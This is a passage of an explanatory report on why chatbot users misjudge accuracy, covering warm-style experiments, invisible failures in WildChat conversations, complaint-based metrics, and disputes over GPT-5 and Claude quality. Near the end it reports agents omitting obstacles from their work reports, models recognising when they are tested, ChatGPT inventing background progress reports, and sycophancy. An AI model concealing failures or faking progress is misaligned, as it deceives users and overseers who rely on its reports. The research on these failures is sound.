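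Half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same content in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could ask the chatbot questions, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The warm style had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. A person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

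These two results can both be true because each question had four options. Someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may pick another wrong one, so more agreement with errors doesn't have to mean fewer right answers. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

Warmth raised agreement with the chatbot's right answers nearly as much as with its wrong ones, so the results do not establish Yazan and colleagues' point that warmth mattered specifically when the chatbot was wrong. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if warmth had no effect, were 0.030 for wrong answers and 0.057 for right ones, on either side of the customary limit of 0.05. A simpler reading is that people go along with a warm chatbot somewhat more often whatever it says, which helps them when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. A warm style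 would then be fairly harmless in a very accurate chatbot, but worse in models like the retrained ones in the Oxford study, which became less accurate as they became warmer.

### What users say they would give up

The same three researchers had earlier asked people directly whether they would accept errors for the sake of a pleasant conversation. For *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), they surveyed 173 Americans. Of these, 113 used both ChatGPT and Google every day, and 60 used Google daily but ChatGPT less often. The table gives their average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5:

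| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Would prefer it because it is humanlike, despite such information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Would prefer it because it is easier to use, despite such information | 3.54 | 2.38 |

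On average, people who used both ChatGPT and Google daily leaned slightly toward accepting some errors in return for what they liked about ChatGPT. However, the survey did not specify how many errors they would have to accept, and they gave nothing up by agreeing. Each statement combines a preference, a reason and a drawback, so someone who likes ChatGPT might agree without weighing the errors. These users also rated ChatGPT slightly more trustworthy than Google, so many of them probably didn't think they were giving up much accuracy. The survey shows that regular users are comfortable with the idea of occasional errors, but it does not show whether they would keep using a pleasant chatbot after finding out how often it had misled them.

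### Too little trust

Readers do notice some errors. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5 had written a true answer to each question, a subtly false one and a grossly false one. In one set, the sun seen from space was white, pale violet or neon green. When people had no warning about errors, the average ratings were 3.98 for true answers, 3.29 for subtly false ones and 2.56 for grossly false ones. The false versions were all fluent, so people were clearly judging by their knowledge as well as by the style. Even so, they rated the subtle falsehoods slightly above the middle of the scale. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 for sensational inventions, such as a "closely guarded secret of space agencies," which are easier to doubt than a wrong year.

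People can also trust a chatbot too little. Rejecting its output when it is right is called *underreliance*, and *The Decision to Verify* found this more often among participants who believed the question was too hard for the chatbot. These participants were better at rejecting wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and they did slightly worse over all six questions. They stated this belief after choosing their answer, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided to disagree. Still, general distrust of chatbots can be as poor a guide as general trust. In the forum example, a reader who expects any well-written answer to be right 82% of the time would be too skeptical of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time.

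A humanlike manner does not always win people over. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those counted its cheerfulness as a negative. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt they were in their quarrels. Most of the chatbot experiments in this section recruited only Americans, and people elsewhere may react differently to a chatbot that talks like a friend.

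### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues' records of visited pages suggest that whether people check a chatbot's answer depends more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Neither the chatbot's correctness nor its warmth made a detectable difference to whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. The researchers treat this trust as an attitude participants already had, but measured it after the task, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had checked and found a mistake.

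Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate. The choice of questions probably contributed, because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could confirm the mistake. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Familiarity with how chatbots work did not make people check more often, but it helped them find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

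## How often do chatbots fail without the user showing it?

In the experiment that gave people a warm chatbot and a search button, the researchers knew which of the chatbot's answers were wrong because they had chosen which answers would be wrong. Companies have no list of wrong answers for ordinary conversations. They can see whether a user complained, clicked a button or came back the next day, but they may count a failed conversation as a success if the user didn't complain.

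Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats with ChatGPT. The people in it got free access in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. In 62,557 of the conversations, something went wrong:

| Kind of failure | Share of failed conversations | What the user did |
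|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 79% | Gave no overt sign of a problem |
| Visible | 12% | Corrected the chatbot, showed frustration or repeated the request |
| Mixed | 9% | Reacted to one problem but not to another |

An *invisible failure* is a conversation in which the chatbot failed but the user gave no overt sign of it. In a mixed case, a user might correct a wrong date but not react when the chatbot ignores one of her instructions. A company that searched only for complaints would have found about one in five failed conversations.

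Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, which analyzes real conversations to find such failures, according to TWiT's *Can your AI be failing silently*. This gives them a commercial interest in the problem being large, though they have published their code and data for others to check.

### What goes wrong

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation can belong to more than one. One type is the confidence trap, in which the chatbot states something false without hedging and the user accepts it. For example, one user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. In reply to further questions, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. When the user asked again which city had the most, it named Chicago without mentioning that it had changed its answer.

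The failure counts as invisible because the user never objected. But the user's last question suggests they had noticed that the numbers didn't fit. Someone who stopped after the first reply would have had the wrong city.

In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. Suppose someone asks when Australia's parliament moved into its present building, and the chatbot replies that parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. A fact-checker would find nothing false in that reply, but the present building opened in 1988, so the user would come away with the wrong date.

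*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one such case, found by OpenAI. A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its epicenter was. ChatGPT confidently gave the location of a different, weaker earthquake and insisted on it when the user objected. The failure was visible only because the user had felt the earthquake.

The most common type of failure in an earlier version of Potts and Sudhof's paper was drift, in which the reply strays from the request, often by adding unwanted material. Other users got the same unhelpful reply repeatedly, or left with their problem unsolved. A catch-all type covers conversations that failed for no identifiable reason.

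Many of these failures begin when a chatbot answers an unclear request without asking what the user means. For the earlier version, a model classified 1,038 failed conversations and labeled 79% of them with this pattern. In one such conversation, a teacher wanted 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a group of colleagues. ChatGPT exceeded the word limit, which was a clear instruction. It also wrote generic advice without asking what the group was for, though many teachers would rather get a generic draft at once than answer questions first.

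### How bad does a failure have to be?

A failure rate of 63% sounds as if ChatGPT was useless most of the time. The earlier version of the paper used conversations from the same collection but got a much lower rate:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Share with a failure | 18% | 63% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 78% | 79% |

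The main difference is probably the definition of failure. The earlier version counted only conversations in which the user didn't achieve her goal, while the current one also counts answers that were inadequate in some respect. In the earlier version, the annotating model rated 84% of conversations good or acceptable. "Acceptable" ranged from a 100-word summary when the user wanted 50 words to a business analysis with invented citations.

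The share of invisible failures hardly changed, so it depends much less on how strictly one defines failure. But it does depend on who judges the conversations and how long they are.

### Models as judges

Potts and Sudhof used language models to analyze 100,000 conversations, which were too many for people to read carefully. Three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately listed signals in each conversation, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a correction by the user. One of the Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, then used the signals to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had shown it.

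To test this second step, the researchers compared the labels that different models gave to the same conversations. They report simple agreement and also kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the label "invisible," the results depended on what the models saw:

| Material the models judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
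| List of signals only | 91% | 0.83 |
| Conversation only | 75% | 0.46 |
| Both | 85% | 0.70 |

Models' labels are more likely to match when the models start from the same list of signals. When the models read only the conversation, three in four labels matched, though slightly more than half would have matched by chance. Agreement was higher on whether the user had corrected the chatbot (kappa 0.70) than on whether the chatbot had made a factual error (kappa 0.49).

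Models can also agree and still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples of a confident error, ChatGPT said that a newly hired employee in Stockholm "would generally be entitled" to parental leave. Opus marked this as incorrect because ChatGPT had not mentioned a minimum period of employment. But employees in Sweden have a right to parental leave from their first day, and their earlier work affects only how much benefit they receive, so the judge apparently mistook a correct answer for a failure.

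For the earlier version, the two researchers each read 100 conversations and thought the annotations were high quality. But they could see the model's analysis as they read, which makes it easier to agree with. Opus also confirmed 93% of the failures it reviewed from another Anthropic model's findings. Neither check shows how often the judges would agree with an expert who looked up the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts.

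### What silence means

Most of the conversations consisted of one user message and one reply (63.5% in the sample for the earlier version). A user who sends only one message has no later message in which to complain, so if the reply is bad, the failure will almost certainly be invisible.

In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. A short calculation shows how much the single-message conversations contribute to the overall figure. Suppose all their failures were invisible, and let x be their share of all failures. Then

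x · 100% + (1 − x) · 50% = 79%

which gives x = 0.58. More than half of the failures would then come from conversations in which the user never wrote again. The 79% is therefore partly a measure of how many people ask one question and leave. The 50% is a better guide to how people react when something goes wrong, because these users kept writing and still gave no sign of a problem in half of the failed conversations.

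Some silent users had surely noticed the error. Someone wrongly told that parliament moved to Canberra in 1931 may doubt it, look it up elsewhere and close the window, leaving the same record as someone who believed the answer. Potts and Sudhof have a separate type for users who give up, the walkaway, but the models could hardly identify it by reading the conversations. They agreed on it only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. The study therefore shows how often users typed nothing that would have alerted a company to a failure, but not how often they accepted a wrong answer.

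A company can also see thumbs-down clicks and whether a user returns, which these transcripts don't show. But a user who believes a false answer has no reason to click thumbs-down, and an annoyed user may close the window without clicking it.

In the earlier version, software development had an unusually high rate of visible failures. Programmers often find out quickly that code doesn't run, and they need to tell the chatbot if they want it fixed. Failures in creative writing were more likely to be drift, or to have no identifiable cause.

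### The same questions, newer models

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, so Potts and Sudhof tested several newer models on 2,000 prompts from single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The fall is larger than the researchers' earlier analysis suggested. For the first version of the paper, Opus judged that 94% of the failures it reviewed would probably persist with a more capable model, because they came from habits such as guessing what the user meant. In the rerun, more than three-quarters of the failures disappeared. Newer models may have learned better habits as well as more facts. However, the rerun did not cover longer conversations, where a model has more chances to lose track of the request.

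The other result, that most failures stayed invisible, is much less informative because the people who wrote these prompts never saw the new answers and so could not have complained about them. To find out whether users miss more or fewer of a current model's errors, researchers would have to study real conversations with that model.

Even a low failure rate affects many people. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a failure rate of only 1% would mean 26 million failures a day.

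### Who complains

People differ in how readily they show that something is wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied this with a newer WildChat sample of about 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. After they removed two large groups of unusual conversations, including one that seems to come from an automated agent in an online game, 20,969 conversations remained. A model then rated the user's fluency, or skill at working with AI, in each conversation as high, moderate, low or minimal.

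The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and the least skilled in only 24%. The paper's percentages translate into these approximate numbers:

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 36 | 76 |
| Visible failure | 38 | 3 |
| Mixed | 12 | 1 |
| Invisible failure | 14 | 21 |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

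The skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. They were also more likely to get part of what they wanted after a failure. When the researchers adjusted for complexity, subject and conversation length, higher skill was associated with more success.

The link between skill and visible failures is partly circular. The model that rated users' skill counted behavior such as refining a request over several messages as a sign of skill, and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. People who push back will therefore tend to be rated as skilled, and their failures will tend to count as visible. An expert who silently corrects a chatbot's error in her own document might get a low rating. Testing users' skill before the conversations would avoid this problem.

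Still, for a company trying to learn from complaints, the large differences in how often groups complain matter more than whether these users are really skilled.

### How a satisfaction score can mislead

If a company counted a conversation as satisfactory unless the user showed that something was wrong, it would count about 96% of conversations with the least skilled users in the study as satisfactory, and about 50% with the most skilled. Only 76% and 36% of these conversations, respectively, had no failure. The measure therefore ranks the two groups correctly but overstates how well the chatbot worked for both.

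The score can also reverse the order. The number of complaints a group makes is

complaints = failures × share of failures that users show

In the study, the most skilled users reacted to at least one problem in 78% of their failed conversations, and the least skilled in about 14%. Imagine that both groups now bring the same tasks to a chatbot. It fails the skilled users 30 times in 100 and the others 40 times, because they notice fewer of its misunderstandings and so don't correct them. If the two groups show problems at the same rates as before, the results are:

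| Group | Failures per 100 conversations | Failures users show | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Unskilled | 40 | 6 | 94% |

The unskilled users get worse service but appear much happier. At these rates, the chatbot would have to fail them more than five times as often as it fails the skilled users before they complained more.

A company that trains its chatbot on complaints can reduce them either by fixing errors or by making errors more convincing. Suppose the chatbot fails in 20 of 100 conversations and users complain about 10 of those failures. One update might fix 5 of the errors they complained about, while another fixes nothing but makes 5 of those errors convincing enough that users stop complaining about them. Complaints fall from 10 to 5 either way, so the company cannot tell from its complaint data which update fixed errors. This is true whether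 users complain in writing or click thumbs-down.

Complaints also draw attention to some kinds of error more than others. When Opus reviewed failed conversations for the earlier paper, it attributed 20% of visible failures mainly to a lack of knowledge or ability, but no more than 5% of most kinds of invisible failure. Users are more likely to notice that a chatbot can't do something than that it has misread their request. A developer guided by complaints might therefore keep adding abilities without fixing the misreadings.

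### Looking for trouble in the silent conversations

A company can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of conversations, including those without complaints. OpenAI has described a partial solution. Sheahan explains that its models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then try to determine whether ChatGPT was responsible. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. The models also found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed.

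The method misses violations in conversations where the user remains content. For example, if users' moods worsened in a tenth of conversations, and violations were twice as common in those, 82% of violations would still occur in the other conversations. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine. It does not train its models to improve users' moods, which avoids rewarding the models for keeping users cheerful.

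Users also discover some failures too late to prevent the harm. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows, and ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran the macro, lost data and returned to say so. If the user had not come back, the conversation would have looked like a completed task.

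OpenAI's tests of new models also draw on complaints. Its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a hallucination test called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users." Such cases are valuable because they caused real trouble, but if the test includes only flagged cases, as its name suggests, it leaves out every error that nobody flagged.

### Agents that report on their own work

In a conversation, the user at least sees everything the chatbot wrote to her. An agent may work alone for hours, opening files and running programs, and then send a short report. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the file for March is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total that is roughly a twelfth too low. If it doesn't mention March, nothing in the report will look wrong.

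OpenAI tests whether its models tell users when an obstacle, such as a missing file, has blocked their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published when the models were released in November 2026, reports that both failed to mention such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

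OpenAI tests its models for this problem. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, includes a test called "Blocker Deception," as did the October report on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such reports, says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and expects tests to become more misleading over time. A model that reports obstacles more carefully during a test would omit more of them in real work than the test suggests.

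The size of the change is less clear. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, quotes a headline from the technology site The New Stack that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures," but notes that the headline doesn't give the comparison. Twice as likely could mean an increase from 1% to 2% of tasks or from 30% to 60%. Owen advises readers to treat an agent's report that the work is done as a claim to check, and to run the tests themselves.

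ChatGPT had earlier made a cruder version of the same error. In one of Sheahan's cases, it promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave the user delivery times and progress reports. The user waited for hours and grew increasingly frustrated before learning that no work was under way. The user was bound to notice this failure because the product never arrived. A user who receives nearly complete work from an agent has much less reason to ask questions.

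Other companies' models may well have the same problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. That finding is related, but it concerns false statements, which a reader can in principle check against the facts. To catch an omission, the reader has to know what the report should have contained. A programmer can run the code again, but the manager with the sales total would have to open the folder and count the files.

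## Why do users call a model broken when its style changes?

Users who overlook a chatbot's failures can also mistake a working model for a broken one. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 did better on OpenAI's tests, but within hours thousands of people were protesting that it was colder, less capable or both.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o, and its gains in programming were larger. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, GPT-4o solved 30.8%. GPT-5 solved 52.8% without reasoning first and 74.9% with reasoning.

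Users did not always get the reasoning version of GPT-5, because ChatGPT now had a router, software that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons. The router broke on launch day. Altman wrote the next day that it had been down for part of the day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Someone who complained about silly mistakes that evening may well have been describing a real fault, but the broken router doesn't explain why people were still complaining weeks later.

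OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. About a week after the launch, the company made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question," and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In October, Altman promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). GPT-5.1 followed in November with a warmer default and a choice of styles.

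### What people complained about

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots, used language models to label their mood and topics, and compared the weeks before and after each major release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points. Complaints that performance had declined rose by 9.3 points, and complaints about removed features rose by 6.8. Many users were therefore saying that the product worked less well, not only that they missed the old one. After GPT-5.1 came out, the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 points.

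These percentages are rough because the software generated a separate list of topics for each batch of posts and searched each batch only for the topics on its list. People who discuss chatbots on Reddit are also probably more technical than most users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by only 381 accounts over nine days in August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

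The way OpenAI made the change also angered people. Of the 31 posts that described it as forced or imposed, 52% made arguments about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. With so few posts, the exact figure means little. But removing GPT-4o did stop people from trying both models, which was the best way to find out whether GPT-5 was worse.

Complaints about warmth and competence often appeared side by side. Among the comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one person mourned a lost companion, while another said the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. A tester can check the second complaint by giving the old and new models the same problems, but a higher test score would not refute the first, because it describes how someone feels.

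### GPT-4o's retirement

After GPT-4o came back, selecting it no longer guaranteed that it would answer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Late that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat. A user who felt that GPT-4o had suddenly turned stiff may therefore have noticed a real change without realizing that a different model was answering.

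On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. Users also had to pay for access to GPT-4o and select it themselves. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even so, nearly everyone who could choose GPT-4o used another model.

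The announcement set off a second revolt, partly because users found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count under two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
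|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity | 37% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of working together | 11% |

Wu has no separate category for accuracy, and "quality of responses" mostly covers naturalness, empathy, understanding of context and similar qualities. The posts come from people who joined a campaign, with about ten posts from each account, so they are not evidence of what other users thought of the newer models.

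Users who accepted a replacement did not keep it for long either. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They sent the same ten user messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and ran each conversation five times. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies on scales from 1 to 10:

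| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Caution in giving advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis cannot judge whether a chatbot has recognized the crisis, so a user could feel understood by GPT-4o even when it missed the danger.

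The researchers conclude that users misdiagnosed what had changed, but their experiment is too limited to show this. They instructed every model to be warm, which may have removed the difference users were complaining about. They also tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. Most empathy scores were near the top of the scale, leaving little room for one model to stand out. The scoring software belongs to the researchers' company, and they have not yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

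Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more and that people remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and users did not campaign for it in a comparable way. The researchers say this is because few ordinary users chatted with o4-mini, which is possible, but they did not test this.

### When Claude really was worse

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse, and they were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

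The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a series of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

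The second fault began on August 25. Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault affected the step in which the software picks the next token from the most probable candidates. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method discard the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed it in late August. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

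Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test but only 40% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, its score would fall to 79.7%, which looks like ordinary variation. If 16% were misrouted, it would fall to 73.6%, but only if the test ran on the same servers customers used. Anthropic has since promised to test continuously on the systems that serve the public.

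Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's search for the bugs by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. In *Model output quality* (2025), a post on its status page, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

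Some users also accused Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's reply that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot fully check this, but an effort to save money would not easily explain the stray Thai characters in Claude's output.

An observer could not have told from the number of complaints which company had a lasting fault. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 points after the release of Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 9.3 after GPT-5. New weekly usage limits added to the anger at Anthropic. Some people had also expected from the start that the model would get worse. When Opus 4.1 came out, one user advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse.

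### Claude Code in 2026

In a similar dispute in spring 2026, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks," according to Fortune (2026). Critics produced logs of their own sessions, while Anthropic said it had changed the product's settings but had not secretly downgraded the model, VentureBeat reported.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later identified three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a feature that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this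 on April 10.

The last change was to Claude's style. On April 16, after several weeks of testing found no harm, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in most final answers. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the instruction had lowered performance by 3% on one of them, so they withdrew it on April 20.

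The model's parameters had not changed, and developers who reached Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. But Claude Code's users were paying for the whole product, which had become worse. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the program, but many users complained that it had not drawn enough attention to the change. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who thought it was deceptive to publish test results obtained with one system prompt and then change the prompt without notice.

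### How to check for a real decline

The most direct check is to save a set of tasks with known solutions and repeat them when the model seems worse. Since chatbots choose their words partly at random, one bad answer proves little. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A user would need about 290 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the number rises to about 2,900. Few people could detect the smaller fall from their own work, though a company can.

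A blind comparison tests whether the complaint depends on knowing which model is new. The user sends the same prompts to both versions, and someone else hides the names before she picks the better answers. If she had no real preference, she would have about a 1% chance of choosing the old version in at least nine of ten comparisons. A consistent choice shows that the versions differ in a way that matters to her, but someone still has to check the answers to find out whether the new one makes more mistakes.

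Both methods require access to the old version. OpenAI still offers developers GPT-4o, but Wu notes that the latest dated version is from November 2024. The company never released a fixed copy of the later model that ChatGPT users were trying to save, so outsiders can no longer run a fair comparison.

A tester can separate the model from the product around it by changing one thing at a time. For example, she can send the same prompt through the API, without the app's hidden instructions. If the answers are as good as before, the problem is probably in the app's prompt, memory or settings. Recording the date, model name and reasoning setting of each test helps connect a decline to a particular update.

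The user's own tasks may have changed as well. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A new user whose tasks are 80% easy sees it succeed 84% of the time. As she comes to trust it, she gives it harder work. Once only 40% of her tasks are easy, its success rate falls to 72%. She might reasonably feel that the model has got worse, although it hasn't changed. If she repeated her original tasks, it would still succeed at about 84% of them.

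Users can be right or wrong about a model that works and about one that doesn't:

| | Users judged it to be failing | Users judged it to be working |
|---|---|---|
| **Failing** | Claude in August and September 2025, when three faults damaged its answers | GPT-4o, which missed signs of a crisis in scripted tests while its admirers praised its understanding |
| **Not failing** | GPT-5 after OpenAI repaired the router, when users still called it worse despite its better test results | Claude 4 in May 2025, which many users praised for coding |

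Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that negative posts fell by 10.5 points after Claude 4's release, the best reception in their study. Many of the people who praised it were programmers, who could run the code it wrote. The entry for GPT-5 is the most open to dispute, because its test results covered only some of what people used GPT-4o for.

### When style is part of the job

If a chatbot works when it helps people do what they are trying to do, a colder model can work less well. Someone who talks to it for company gains little from a model that scores higher on programming. A novelist may have spent months learning which prompts produce a voice that suits her book, and a more accurate model with a different voice can undo that work. Her complaint describes a real loss, even if "broken" is the wrong word for a model that runs as its developers intended.

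A change in style can also affect the quality of a model's work, as Anthropic's word limit did. A programmer who complained that Claude had become curt and was writing worse code could have been right about both, with the word limit as the cause.

But people can miss a style that was bad for them. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5 on OpenAI's tests, even after the company withdrew the April 2025 update. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that take their side, so some of the warmth that users missed may have been agreement. If so, a company that restored all of that warmth would also bring back the sycophancy.

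When a model is used as a writing partner, testers can separate a change in style from a loss of ability. One writer quoted by Rahimzadeh and colleagues said that GPT-4o had noticed symbolism and irony without prompting, whereas GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. A tester could give both models an unpublished story with a contradiction in its plot and see which one finds it, then ask the writer to compare the models' comments without being told which model wrote which. A companion is harder to test because the benefit or harm may appear only in how the user is living months later.

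## What would make accuracy pay?

Companies earn little from improvements that customers take months to notice or never notice. Any remedy therefore has to improve users' decisions without causing companies that adopt it to lose customers to those that don't.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

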